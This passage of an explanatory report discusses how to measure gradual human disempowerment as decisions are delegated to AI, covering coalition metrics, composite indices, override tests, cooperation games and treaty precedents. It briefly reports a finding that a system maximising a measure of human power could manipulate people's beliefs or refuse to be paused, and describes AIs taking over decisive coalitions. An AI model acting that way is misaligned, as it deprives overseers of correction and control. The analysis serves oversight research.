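Mathematicians call such a group an oligarchy, according to *Arrovian juntas*. Its members get their way whenever they agree, and each of them has a veto. If the rule must always rank one option above another, the oligarchy can have only one member, a dictator.

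This condition describes how concentrated power is and doesn't require humans to have lost it. If the hypothetical board had five human directors and required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five directors. If it had five independent AIs and decided by majority, it would have ten minimal coalitions, so it would not be in the terminal state even though no human had a vote. Boudreaux's description of the end state adds that the AIs are in control. An analyst would therefore need to know both that only one minimal coalition is left and who is in it.

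The board could also reach the terminal state sooner than the table suggests. If its three AI members were copies of one model and always voted alike, they would in effect be a single member with three of the five votes, and that member alone would be the only minimal coalition.

Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to return from the end state. The AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

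Voting theory can describe the problem of regaining power. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies groups that vote on their own voting rule, and calls a rule self-maintaining if no other rule could replace it in such a vote. Something similar happens on the hypothetical five-member board if it chooses its own members. Once AIs hold three seats, the two remaining humans can't vote them out if they want to stay. The third AI seat is therefore the point of no return, even though the board still has ten minimal coalitions and looks far from the terminal state. But if shareholders choose the directors, they could replace even a board of five AIs. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring the distance to the terminal state, but that distance could be a poor guide to whether people can still regain control.

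A list of coalitions doesn't show whether people have lost skills. A board's coalitions would look the same if its five human directors kept full voting rights but none of them could run the company without its software any more. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the loss of skills with equations in which human capability and delegation affect each other. People need some capability and practice to learn, and they forget what they don't use. Park and colleagues calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and identified a critical threshold for the loss of capability.

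*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both effective influence and any realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. If a coalition of AIs made every decision but people could still dissolve it, they would not be permanently disempowered.

### Markets, ministries and missing records

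Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to "a wide variety of decisionmaking processes". The metrics fit committees, courts and legislatures best, because these have known members and a known rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social choice theory defines a rule for a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision, so majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are different mathematical objects. An analyst can still compare a board before and after it adds a member if it is clear who the members are.

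A market has no such list of who can decide. In the crash of May 2010, a large seller's algorithm and many high-frequency firms helped move prices, but no group of them had agreed on a price or could have imposed one. RAND's model could describe how the seller decided to sell, but not how prices formed in the market. This is a serious gap, because the argument about gradual disempowerment relies heavily on competition between firms.

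Bureaucracies have official lists of who decides, but decisions take different paths. An application for benefits may pass through a program, a clerk, a supervisor and sometimes a court. The analyst has to choose where the decision begins and whether a supervisor who approves nearly everything counts as a member. At the hypothetical bank, the software is a minimal coalition by itself when it settles an application without an officer. For the other applications, the officer is formally decisive but nearly always follows the software.

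Influence is also usually partial. The voting-power method gives each member a score between zero and one, but it counts only votes, so an adviser without a vote scores zero however persuasive it is. Measuring an adviser's influence requires an experiment like the coin-flip one, in which researchers vary the advice and measure how often the decision follows it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's power as their capacity to attain their goals, taking account of their beliefs, limited rationality and social norms, so it doesn't need a list of voters. Boudreaux's new ability to write apps would count as a gain on this measure. But the paper did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power, which is central to the collective decisions that interest RAND.

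Even where the model fits, applying it would require data from inside institutions. Legislatures publish their votes, but companies seldom disclose who drew up the shortlist for a decision. Kulveit and colleagues propose some indicators that outsiders could estimate, such as the share of widely consumed content that humans create and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made "primarily" by AI, which would require the same internal records as RAND's metrics. Analyzing coalitions could at least make "primarily" more precise, by testing whether the humans involved could have decided differently without an AI's agreement.

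In the interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking over time how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI has authority over one task or many. An organisation could collect these figures without listing every coalition, and a consistent error in them would matter less if the trend's direction was right. But they are proxies, not derived from the model's mathematics, and a low override rate remains ambiguous. The trend could also stay steady past a turning point such as the third AI seat.

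### Audits, thresholds and rehearsals

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop "agency evaluations" alongside existing tests of AI models' capabilities, safety and alignment. These would measure when an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options reach people. RAND is now working on "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use when a new model comes out. Much of a model's effect would depend on how an organisation used it, though, since one company could give it a vote on the board while another used it to take minutes. A test before release could show whether a model tends to leave out options, but not whether an organisation will let it draw up the list of options.

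The RAND researchers suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They add that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on AI risk, could measure the composition of coalitions alongside reliability and security.

On the hypothetical board with three AI seats, a rule that every majority must include at least one human would remove the all-AI coalition and leave the nine mixed ones. The two humans could then block any proposal by voting together, but they still couldn't pass one without an AI. The rule would also abandon anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter who casts which vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule satisfies anonymity together with three other conditions. Giving up anonymity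 may be reasonable when some of the voters are machines, but the protection depends on the humans' judgement, because a single human director who approves whatever the AIs propose would satisfy the requirement every time.

Moon and Boudreaux also want governments and organisations to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because no single step towards disempowerment has to look catastrophic. Their last recommendation is to benchmark "reversibility capacity", meaning whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if necessary. That takes people with the relevant expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and working arrangements for deliberating together. A bank could test this by switching off its lending software for a day and checking how many applications its officers decided, and how well. The test requires no list of coalitions, so it would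 also work in the bureaucracies and trading firms that fit the rest of the model badly.

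## What the cases have in common, and what happens when they are combined

None of the measures of delegation has all the properties that make carbon dioxide easy to total.

| | Unit | Denominator | Stock or flow | Who holds the data | Link to harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Molecule | All molecules in dry air | Stock | Anyone with an analyser | Tested, from concentration to trapped heat | Very slow |
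| Automated trading | Order, trade or sum of money | All orders, trades or money traded | Flow | Exchanges and regulators | Weak; safeguards seem to matter more | Seconds for one algorithm, very hard for all |
| Management of workers | Firm or worker | All firms or workers surveyed | Mostly stock | Survey organisers | Weak; depends on the type of practice | No records |
| Agent payments | Payment or dollar | All x402 payments | Flow | Anyone for blockchains, card networks for the rest | Untested | No records |
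| Official decisions | AI system or document | None for registers, all sampled texts for text studies | Stock for registers, flow for texts | Governments and researchers | Untested | No records |
| AI agents' logs | Turn, session or tool call | One company's total | Flow | AI companies | Some signs of harm in chats | Records for single actions only |
| Published tools | Tool or download | All public tools found | Stock for tools, flow for downloads | Anyone | Untested | No records |
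| RAND's model | Minimal coalition | All minimal coalitions | Stock | The institutions themselves | By definition | A separate proposed measure |

In every field, another reasonable choice of unit could have produced a very different figure. Measurements from one field or country also can't stand in for measurements from others. Knowing everything about the Tokyo exchange, for example, would not help anyone estimate delegation in Madrid's rosters, so a world total would need measurements in every field and most countries.

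Blockchains and tool directories, which anyone can read, show the least about who made a decision. Transcripts of agents' work show much more, but companies keep them internal. European trade reports name the decision-maker, but they go to regulators, not the public.

The cases differ most in their denominators. An exchange knows how many orders it received, but a government with a register of AI systems usually doesn't know how many decisions its officials make in a year, so it can't turn its count into a share. The measured levels of delegation also vary widely. Under broad definitions, almost all professional trading and most US firms' management of staff already count as algorithmic, while the sums that agents verifiably spend are tiny. An average of these figures would partly reflect which definitions were used.

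### An index from three made-up shares

Suppose a statistics office wants one number anyway. It picks three domains and finds that software makes 70% of the decisions in share trading, 20% in staff rosters and 0.1% in household payments. (These figures are invented.) It multiplies each share by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1:

index = *w*₁ × 0.70 + *w*₂ × 0.20 + *w*₃ × 0.001

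The next year, software's share falls to 60% in trading, stays at 20% in rosters and rises to 10% in payments.

| Weights for trading, rosters and payments | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With other weights, the office could get any first-year value between 0.001 and 0.70. Depending on the weights, it could also report a rise, a fall or no change in the second year, all with correct arithmetic. This is more troubling, because people often defend a rough index by saying that its trend is still meaningful.

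Adding the three shares is also a choice. The office could instead multiply them and take the cube root, which gives 0.05 for the first year. If the payments share then doubled to 0.2%, this version would rise by 26%, while the equally weighted average would barely move. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores how countries govern AI, lists indicator selection, scoring, weighting, normalisation and aggregation as choices that any composite requires. That index had an independent statistical check of its robustness. Such a check can show how far a result moves when the weights change, but not which weights are right.

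Once governments have chosen a period, the weight for methane can be calculated from physics. There is no comparable way to calculate weights for delegation. Weighting by money would favour trading, while weighting by the number of people affected might favour rosters. Someone who feared a single terrible mistake would weight by the worst case, and might put none of these three domains near the top.

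Researchers can't estimate the weights from data because there is no agreed measure of how much delegation in each domain reduces a society's influence over its own course. The weights may not be fixed either. Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one system to spread to others, in which case the effect of delegation in finance would depend on how much governments had delegated too.

### Counting one decision three times

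Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. A traveller might ask an agent to plan a trip, and that agent might hand the choice of hotel to a second agent, which pays a third to rank the options. If each agent's provider reports the hotel as a delegated decision, the total is three, although the traveller delegated only one choice of hotel.

Carbon accounts mostly avoid this problem because they count coal where someone burns it, however many firms bought and sold it first. Economists avoid it in GDP by counting only the value each firm adds. But nobody can say how much each agent added to the choice of hotel. The office could count only the first step, from a person to an agent, but then "book me a hotel" and "run our purchasing for the next year" would each count as one delegation.

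Software also creates decisions that nobody used to make. Suppose a shop manager sets 100 prices a month, and the owner installs software that makes another 9,900 small price changes in between. The delegated share rises from zero to 99%, though the manager still sets the same 100 prices. She has lost some influence, since her prices now last hours instead of weeks, but 99% seems a poor measure of that loss. If the office fixed the denominator at the 100 decisions people made before, the share would stay at zero, and the index would leave out the software that now determines what most customers pay.

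### An index of what agents could do

The index in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by using a fixed list of tasks. Two language models rated all 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations, on a four-level scale. At the first level, an AI agent has no useful role in the task; at the second, it helps a person who does the work; at the third, it carries out substantial parts by itself; and at the fourth, it completes the whole task. The researchers weighted tasks by importance and frequency within each occupation, then weighted occupations by employment in 146 countries. They conclude that 35.2% of the world's task time can be at least partly delegated to agents, and 2.5% can be fully delegated.

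The task weights matter little. Giving all tasks within an occupation the same weight raises the headline figure from 35.2% to 38.6%. The choice of rater matters much more, since using one model's ratings alone gives 35.3% and using the other's gives 51.4%. The researchers had decided in advance to take the lower rating where the two disagreed. Taking the higher one would have given about 51.5% (35.3 + 51.4 − 35.2), because every task that either model placed in the top two levels would then have counted.

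The weights may be stable because everything on the list is an ordinary work task and every worker counts once. A year of a central banker's work counts as much as a year of a cashier's. That makes sense in a study of labour, but it is odd in a measure of who runs a society.

The index also measures what agents could do, regardless of what employers or the law allow. Across 101 countries, it correlates strongly (0.86) with use of Claude per working-age adult, so countries where agents could do more also seem to use AI more. But greater use doesn't necessarily mean that people have delegated more control, because they can use Claude all day and still make every decision themselves.

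### When delegation gives people more control

Even with perfect weights, an index might measure the wrong thing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many would be glad of the help.

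*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what people want, could increase people's effective control. Refusing to do so could then be a grave mistake. If so, more delegation would be good in some domains and bad in others, and the statistics office would need to know the sign of each weight as well as its size.

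Existing indexes differ on whether more automation should raise or lower a score. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a tool for judging business opportunities, gives a firm 1 point if people make all its recurring decisions and 9 if more than 55% are fully automated. A negotiator worried about disempowerment might want to reverse that scale.

The LessWrong post suggests several ways to tell the two kinds of use apart. Researchers could interview people about how they work with AI, ask whether they feel disempowered, or test whether they can predict what a system will do. On this view, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result. Self-reports have a weakness, though, since Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others.

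Formal measures of power are another option. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power roughly as an agent's ability to achieve its goals from its current position, averaged over a range of goals it might have. Suppose a manager might want any of four rosters: the cheapest, the most flexible, the fairest, or one that makes an exception for an employee with a sick parent. She can produce the last two by hand. New software can produce the first three but allows no exceptions.

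| How likely she is to want each roster | Power by hand | Power with software |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% for the exception, 10% for each of the others | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Whether the software empowers or disempowers her therefore depends on what she is likely to want, which is the problem of weights in another form. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges this sensitivity to the chosen range of goals.

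The average also assumes that people make the best possible use of their options. The post gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The owner can in principle do anything but has gained very little in practice. The post also warns that a reasonable measure of power may be a bad goal to give an AI system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* found that a system built to increase its measure of human power could have incentives to manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes to refuse to be paused.

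A more direct approach compares a person who has an AI adviser with the same person alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) subtracts what someone can expect to attain with the adviser from what they could have attained without it, judging both by their original goals. A saver who could have earned $500 alone but expects $400 with the adviser would score 100, and one who expects $700 would score −200. In theory, the sign correctly shows whether the advice has harmed the person (positive) or helped them (negative). But the paper leaves changes in the person's goals for later work, and nobody can observe how a whole economy would have done without AI.

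### Do people catch the mistakes?

The post's most practical suggestion is to send human overseers cases they should flag and see whether they do. For example, planting incorrect drafts in a benefits official's queue would make the official's override rate much easier to interpret.

Two officials each review the same 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. One rejects exactly those ten. The other rejects one wrong recommendation and nine correct ones, which is no better than picking at random, yet both have an override rate of 10%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must measure catching errors together with leaving correct output alone. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) proposes an index that would not distinguish between the two officials. It is the plain average of four scores, one of which is the proportion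 of operational decisions that go ahead without a human override, and that score would be 0.9 for both.

A simple agreement rate does not show whether people were right to follow the AI. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched from their own answer to the AI's. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, but the other 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

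Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments. This percentage understates the risk from bad advice, because the total includes cases in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, persists with AI tools. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a result from pathology may not apply to a benefits office, and each office would have to test its own staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the software, and requiring people to give a reason whether they agree or disagree.

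A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that planted errors mostly cover failures that somebody expected and can easily turn into a test. They would miss an official who spots a real problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an office that takes months to respond.

### A dashboard and a scale from 0 to 1

*Tracking AI Influence* is a website for following gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems and shows them alongside recent news. The site doesn't describe a formula for combining the indicators, so it avoids the problem of choosing weights. But its stated purpose is to track AI's influence, and people's influence doesn't necessarily fall as much as AI's rises. If tenants use a chatbot to write better letters to their landlord, both the chatbot and the tenants gain influence on housing disputes.

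The forecasting platform Metaculus has an AI Diffusion Index, built from 21 questions about how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030. The index measures expected adoption, and the same objection applies to it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* starts from people's influence instead. It places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). People can score high without supervising every action, as long as they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI.

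The paper gives no way to calculate a position and says that this is not "a calibrated scale". It also leaves open how to treat unequally shared influence. If a thousand people directed every AI system in a country and everyone else had no say, the country could be placed near either end.

The paper proposes measuring narrower quantities, such as the probability that people detect a specified danger in time and the probability that they stop it once they have detected it. Suppose a hospital staged 20 faults in its medication software, and staff noticed 16 in time and stopped 12 of those. The two rates would be 80% and 75%. Multiplying them gives the share of all faults that staff stopped, 60%, and nobody has to choose weights to combine them.

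### Three indicators or one number?

A small set of indicators seems the better basis for most decisions: the delegated share, the override rate (backed by a test with planted errors) and how hard it would be to take the function back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues for separate measures because economic benefit, oversight, people's ability to contest decisions and the capacity to recover can move in different directions.

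More invented figures for the three domains show what the extra columns add.

| Domain | Delegated share | Overrides | Planted errors caught | Time to take the function back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 70% | 2% | 90% | One day |
| Staff rosters | 20% | 2% | 30% | Six months |
| Household payments | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | One hour |

Judged by delegated share alone, trading needs attention first. Rosters look worse when the other columns are included, because managers miss most of the errors and would need half a year to resume the work. People can agree on this even if they disagree about how important trading and rosters are relative to each other. Override rates are identical for the two, so they would not have revealed this difference.

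Even with separate indicators, someone may have to judge whether a change is an improvement, such as when the delegated share rises and people also catch more errors. Whoever combines the indicators into an index makes the same judgement by choosing the weights, but fewer people will notice it.

Of these indicators, the cost of taking a function back is the most like carbon dioxide. Firms could express it in money or working days, which can be added across domains, and it accumulates over years as skills fade and staff leave. Keeping trained people and independent equipment would reduce it.

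Adding up each bank's own estimate would still understate the cost for the country, perhaps badly. One bank could replace its software by hiring loan officers from its rivals, but if every bank tried this in the same month, there wouldn't be enough officers.

A single number is still defensible. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) list two advantages of composite indicators: they attract public interest and let people compare countries over time. They also warn that a summary figure may invite simplistic conclusions, and recommend using it together with the indicators behind it. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, similarly defend such indices as simplifications that help focus policy debates.

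A more practical argument is that somebody will combine the indicators anyway. A government with ten auditors has to choose whether to audit trading firms or employers, and its choice implies a view of which matters more. If it publishes the weight it gives each indicator, others can at least dispute those weights.

The statistics office could limit the damage by calculating its index under every set of weights that informed people consider reasonable, and reporting a rise or fall only when the index moves in the same direction under all of them. It would report neither for the two years of invented shares above, because the direction depends on the weights.

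## What the lack of a shared measure does to international agreement

An index that often shows neither a rise nor a fall would disappoint negotiators. But an agreement can use measurement to show that a problem is growing, set a limit, divide the burden among countries, and check that each keeps its promise. Few agreements use one number for all of these purposes. Even the climate treaties use a mix of parts per million, degrees and tonnes.

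Delegation to AI lacks measures for most of these purposes. Records can show growth within a single field, as Japan's register does for high-speed trading. But no research shows how much delegation is too much, so negotiators have no basis for a limit. They also couldn't divide the burden among countries, because nobody can convert a cut in Spain's automated rosters into an equivalent cut in Japan's automated trades. Checking compliance would depend mostly on firms' own records, and even financial regulators don't yet use a common definition of AI when they collect those.

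Laboratory games suggest that the missing limit may do the most damage.

### Ten players and a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at a German university play a game in groups of ten. Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player in the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

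The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. Then they chose how much to contribute.

When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than promised. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, since all ten reached 150 when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

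In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computer picked it at random after the players had contributed. No group gave the 200 chips that would have guaranteed avoiding the loss. Only one gave more than 100, which gave it a 7% chance of avoiding the loss, and it still suffered the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold (166 chips on average, against 152) but contributed about half as much (77, against 151).

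The players' incentives explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and everyone gives 15 chips, a player who holds one back saves €1 but loses more than €15. If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 and everyone gives 20 chips to be safe, holding one back still saves €1. The player loses 5 cents in returns and becomes one percentage point more likely to lose €15, an expected loss of 15 cents. On average, the player comes out 80 cents ahead, while the other nine lose 20 cents each, or €1.80 in total. Every player has the same reason to hold back every expensive chip, which makes the game a small version of Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability.

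The same reasoning gives a condition for when cooperation can hold:

*X* ≥ (*c* − *b*) × (*Q*max − *Q*min)

*X* is each player's loss, *c* is the price of an expensive chip, *b* is the return on a chip, and the last bracket is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. With the amounts in the game, the width can be at most 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using five ranges and ten groups for each.

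| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. No group in the third row avoided it, although the range was only ten chips wider. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a replication.

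When players know the threshold, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The agreement needs no court or fines, because cheating brings on the disaster. But nobody has proposed even a rough range for the level of delegation to AI at which a society would lose control of its course, so fear of crossing that level is unlikely to sustain an agreement.

But the players had a perfect measure in every version of the game. The chips were identical and easy to count, and everyone learned afterwards what each player had given. Cooperation still collapsed when the threshold was too uncertain. By the same logic, a perfect index of delegation would not secure cooperation unless governments also knew roughly where the danger began. Climate negotiators already face this problem. One estimate puts the danger level for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550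 ppm of carbon dioxide. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, countries could recognise 350 as the best limit and still end up above 550.

Delegation may have no threshold, since people could lose influence little by little. That might be worse for cooperation than an uncertain threshold, as groups in related games contributed less when there was no threshold than when there was an uncertain one.

The games are much simpler than negotiations between governments. The students had equal means, played for small sums and could not punish anyone who cheated. Governments bargain for decades and can retaliate, which makes cooperation easier, but they are unequal and some may doubt that there is any danger. The games also rest on the assumption that contributing is good for the group, while people still dispute whether limiting delegation is.

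### Ozone and biodiversity

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where natural consequences don't enforce an agreement, the agreement needs its own means of enforcement. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join.

The protocol also had a good measure. Each chemical has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of the refrigerant CFC-11. The solvent CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, and halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore produced 140 weighted tonnes. Adding imports and subtracting exports gave its consumption. The original treaty froze weighted production and consumption of CFCs at their 1986 levels and scheduled a 50% cut in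 both by the end of the 1990s. Governments later replaced the planned cut with a complete phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol set separate limits for CFCs and halons, so a country couldn't make up for extra halons by cutting CFCs. A treaty on delegation could likewise set separate limits for delegating trading and rosters to AI, without comparing the two.

Outsiders can check the result by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced about half the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

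The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments signed in 1992, has no shared unit for measuring biodiversity. A hectare of rainforest is not equivalent to a hectare of tundra, and there is no agreed way to compare the value of a beetle with that of a whale. In 2010 the convention's members set 20 targets for 2020. The UN's final assessment found that the world had fully met none of them and partly met six.

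Some of those targets did have numbers, such as the promise to protect 17% of land and 10% of the sea. By 2020 countries had come close on land, but area is a poor measure of protection. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that protected areas tend to lie on high, steep or remote land, which few people would have farmed or built on anyway. A government can therefore approach the target while protecting little land that was at risk.

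Measurement alone may not explain why Montreal succeeded and the biodiversity convention failed, because the two treaties differ in nearly every other respect as well. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The US government expected the health benefits of phasing out CFCs to far exceed the costs. A fund helped poorer countries pay, and trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out. Biodiversity loss, by contrast, comes from farming, fishing, logging and building by hundreds of millions of people. The convention has no comparable penalty, and the United States never joined it.

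Climate change, the third case, has an excellent measure but many sources and a weak penalty for staying out, and greenhouse gas concentrations have kept rising. The other causes therefore probably explain more of Montreal's success than the measure does, although the parties could hardly have set national quotas without the weights or detected the CFC-11 emissions without the air samples.

Delegation, like biodiversity loss, takes many forms and has many contributors. It resembles CFC production in that a few companies supply the most capable models. But much of the software that sets rosters or executes trades comes from elsewhere, and some of it isn't AI.

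### Limits that need no total

States have often banned an act without first measuring how much of it was going on. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were widely used. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and sets no quota. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining.

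In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated the principle at the Security Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also renewed his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for international red lines against unacceptable AI risks more generally. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

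A ban on delegating nuclear launches to AI needs no unit, denominator or weights. RAND's suggested minimum of human participation in high-stakes decisions would also avoid the problem of weights. But such rules are hard for outsiders to check, and they usually concern formal authority. For example, a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might make the official decision but have little real say in it.

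Governments can make a red line clear, even though the real threshold may never be. A clear line solves part of the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, because everyone knows what to do. But it doesn't restore the automatic punishment, because a country that steps slightly over an agreed line may suffer nothing. Other countries still have to notice and respond.

Equipment rules are another option. Early rules on oil pollution allowed a tanker to discharge up to 60 litres of oil per nautical mile, which nobody could reliably check at sea. Later rules, under the MARPOL treaty, required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks to keep it from mixing with oil. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that shipowners often broke the discharge limits but almost all complied with the equipment rule.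 Barrett and Dannenberg also cite MARPOL as a case where a standard became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted it.

Regulators could inspect some AI safeguards in much the same way, for example by checking whether a trading firm has a hard block on large orders, or whether a delivery platform employs people who are allowed to overrule its software. But those employees have to notice when to step in, whereas a separate ballast tank works without anyone thinking about it.

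### What a bad measure would invite

Agreeing on a poor measure could be worse than having none. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Because the gas traps so much heat, destroying one tonne counted as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that Russian factories destroying HFC-23 and another powerful gas, SF₆, raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra. The 11,700 figure was scientifically reasonable, but the rule for awarding credits gave factories a reason to produce more of the gas.

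A cap on delegation would be much easier to game. At the hypothetical bank, software settles 80% of the 1,000 loan applications without an officer. If a treaty capped the share at 50%, the bank could have an officer confirm 500 automatic refusals in a single batch. Its share would fall to 30% without changing any loan decision. The bank could also lower its share by splitting each large loan into several human decisions, which would raise the total number of decisions. Neither trick would give anyone more control, and the batch approvals would make the official figures harder to interpret. The operators who paid themselves through x402 put more effort than this into inflating their apparent activity.

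### Could a few companies agree instead?

AI companies could agree to limits on what they build without measuring how people use it. Computing power is a convenient basis for such limits because it has many properties that delegation lacks. An arithmetic operation counts the same in any data centre, operations can be added up, and large data centres are hard to hide.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take

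6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A limit on capability, such as success on a set of dangerous tasks, would be closer to what people fear, but evaluators would have to agree on the tests and keep replacing them as models improved.

Having fewer parties would not change the basic incentive in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, because their condition for cooperation depends on each player's own loss and costs, not on the number of players. A small group still has an advantage, because its members can watch one another closely and retaliate.

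Limits on computing or capability would do more to prevent active loss of control than to reduce delegation, because employers could let existing models schedule every worker in Europe. Such limits might still slow delegation by delaying models that can do jobs people now keep for themselves.

### What the accords of 2026 would measure

In the autumn of 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Eight days later, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the text of November's Paris Call online as *Paris Declaration on AI safety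 and security* (2026). Two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

| | What people would measure or report | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Tests of models before release; serious safety incidents; models that cross capability thresholds | Independent evaluators and governments, perhaps through a new international institution |
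| White House Accord, 29 September | Models' capabilities and alignment; whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's own board |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; serious cyber and "AI control incidents" | The public, for findings that aren't sensitive; governments and companies, for incidents |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Independent evaluations of powerful systems; serious incidents and near misses | Other countries |

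All four concern AI models and accidents. None would involve measuring how many decisions people hand over to the software, how often they overrule it, or how long they would need to take the work back.

The Call for Control comes closest in its aims. Its signatories declare that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", but their practical requests concern testing, incidents and capability thresholds. In the Paris Call, signatories list "growing autonomy" and loss of control among the risks of frontier models and promise common methods for evaluating those risks. A model that can work alone for a day does not increase delegation until someone lets it do so.

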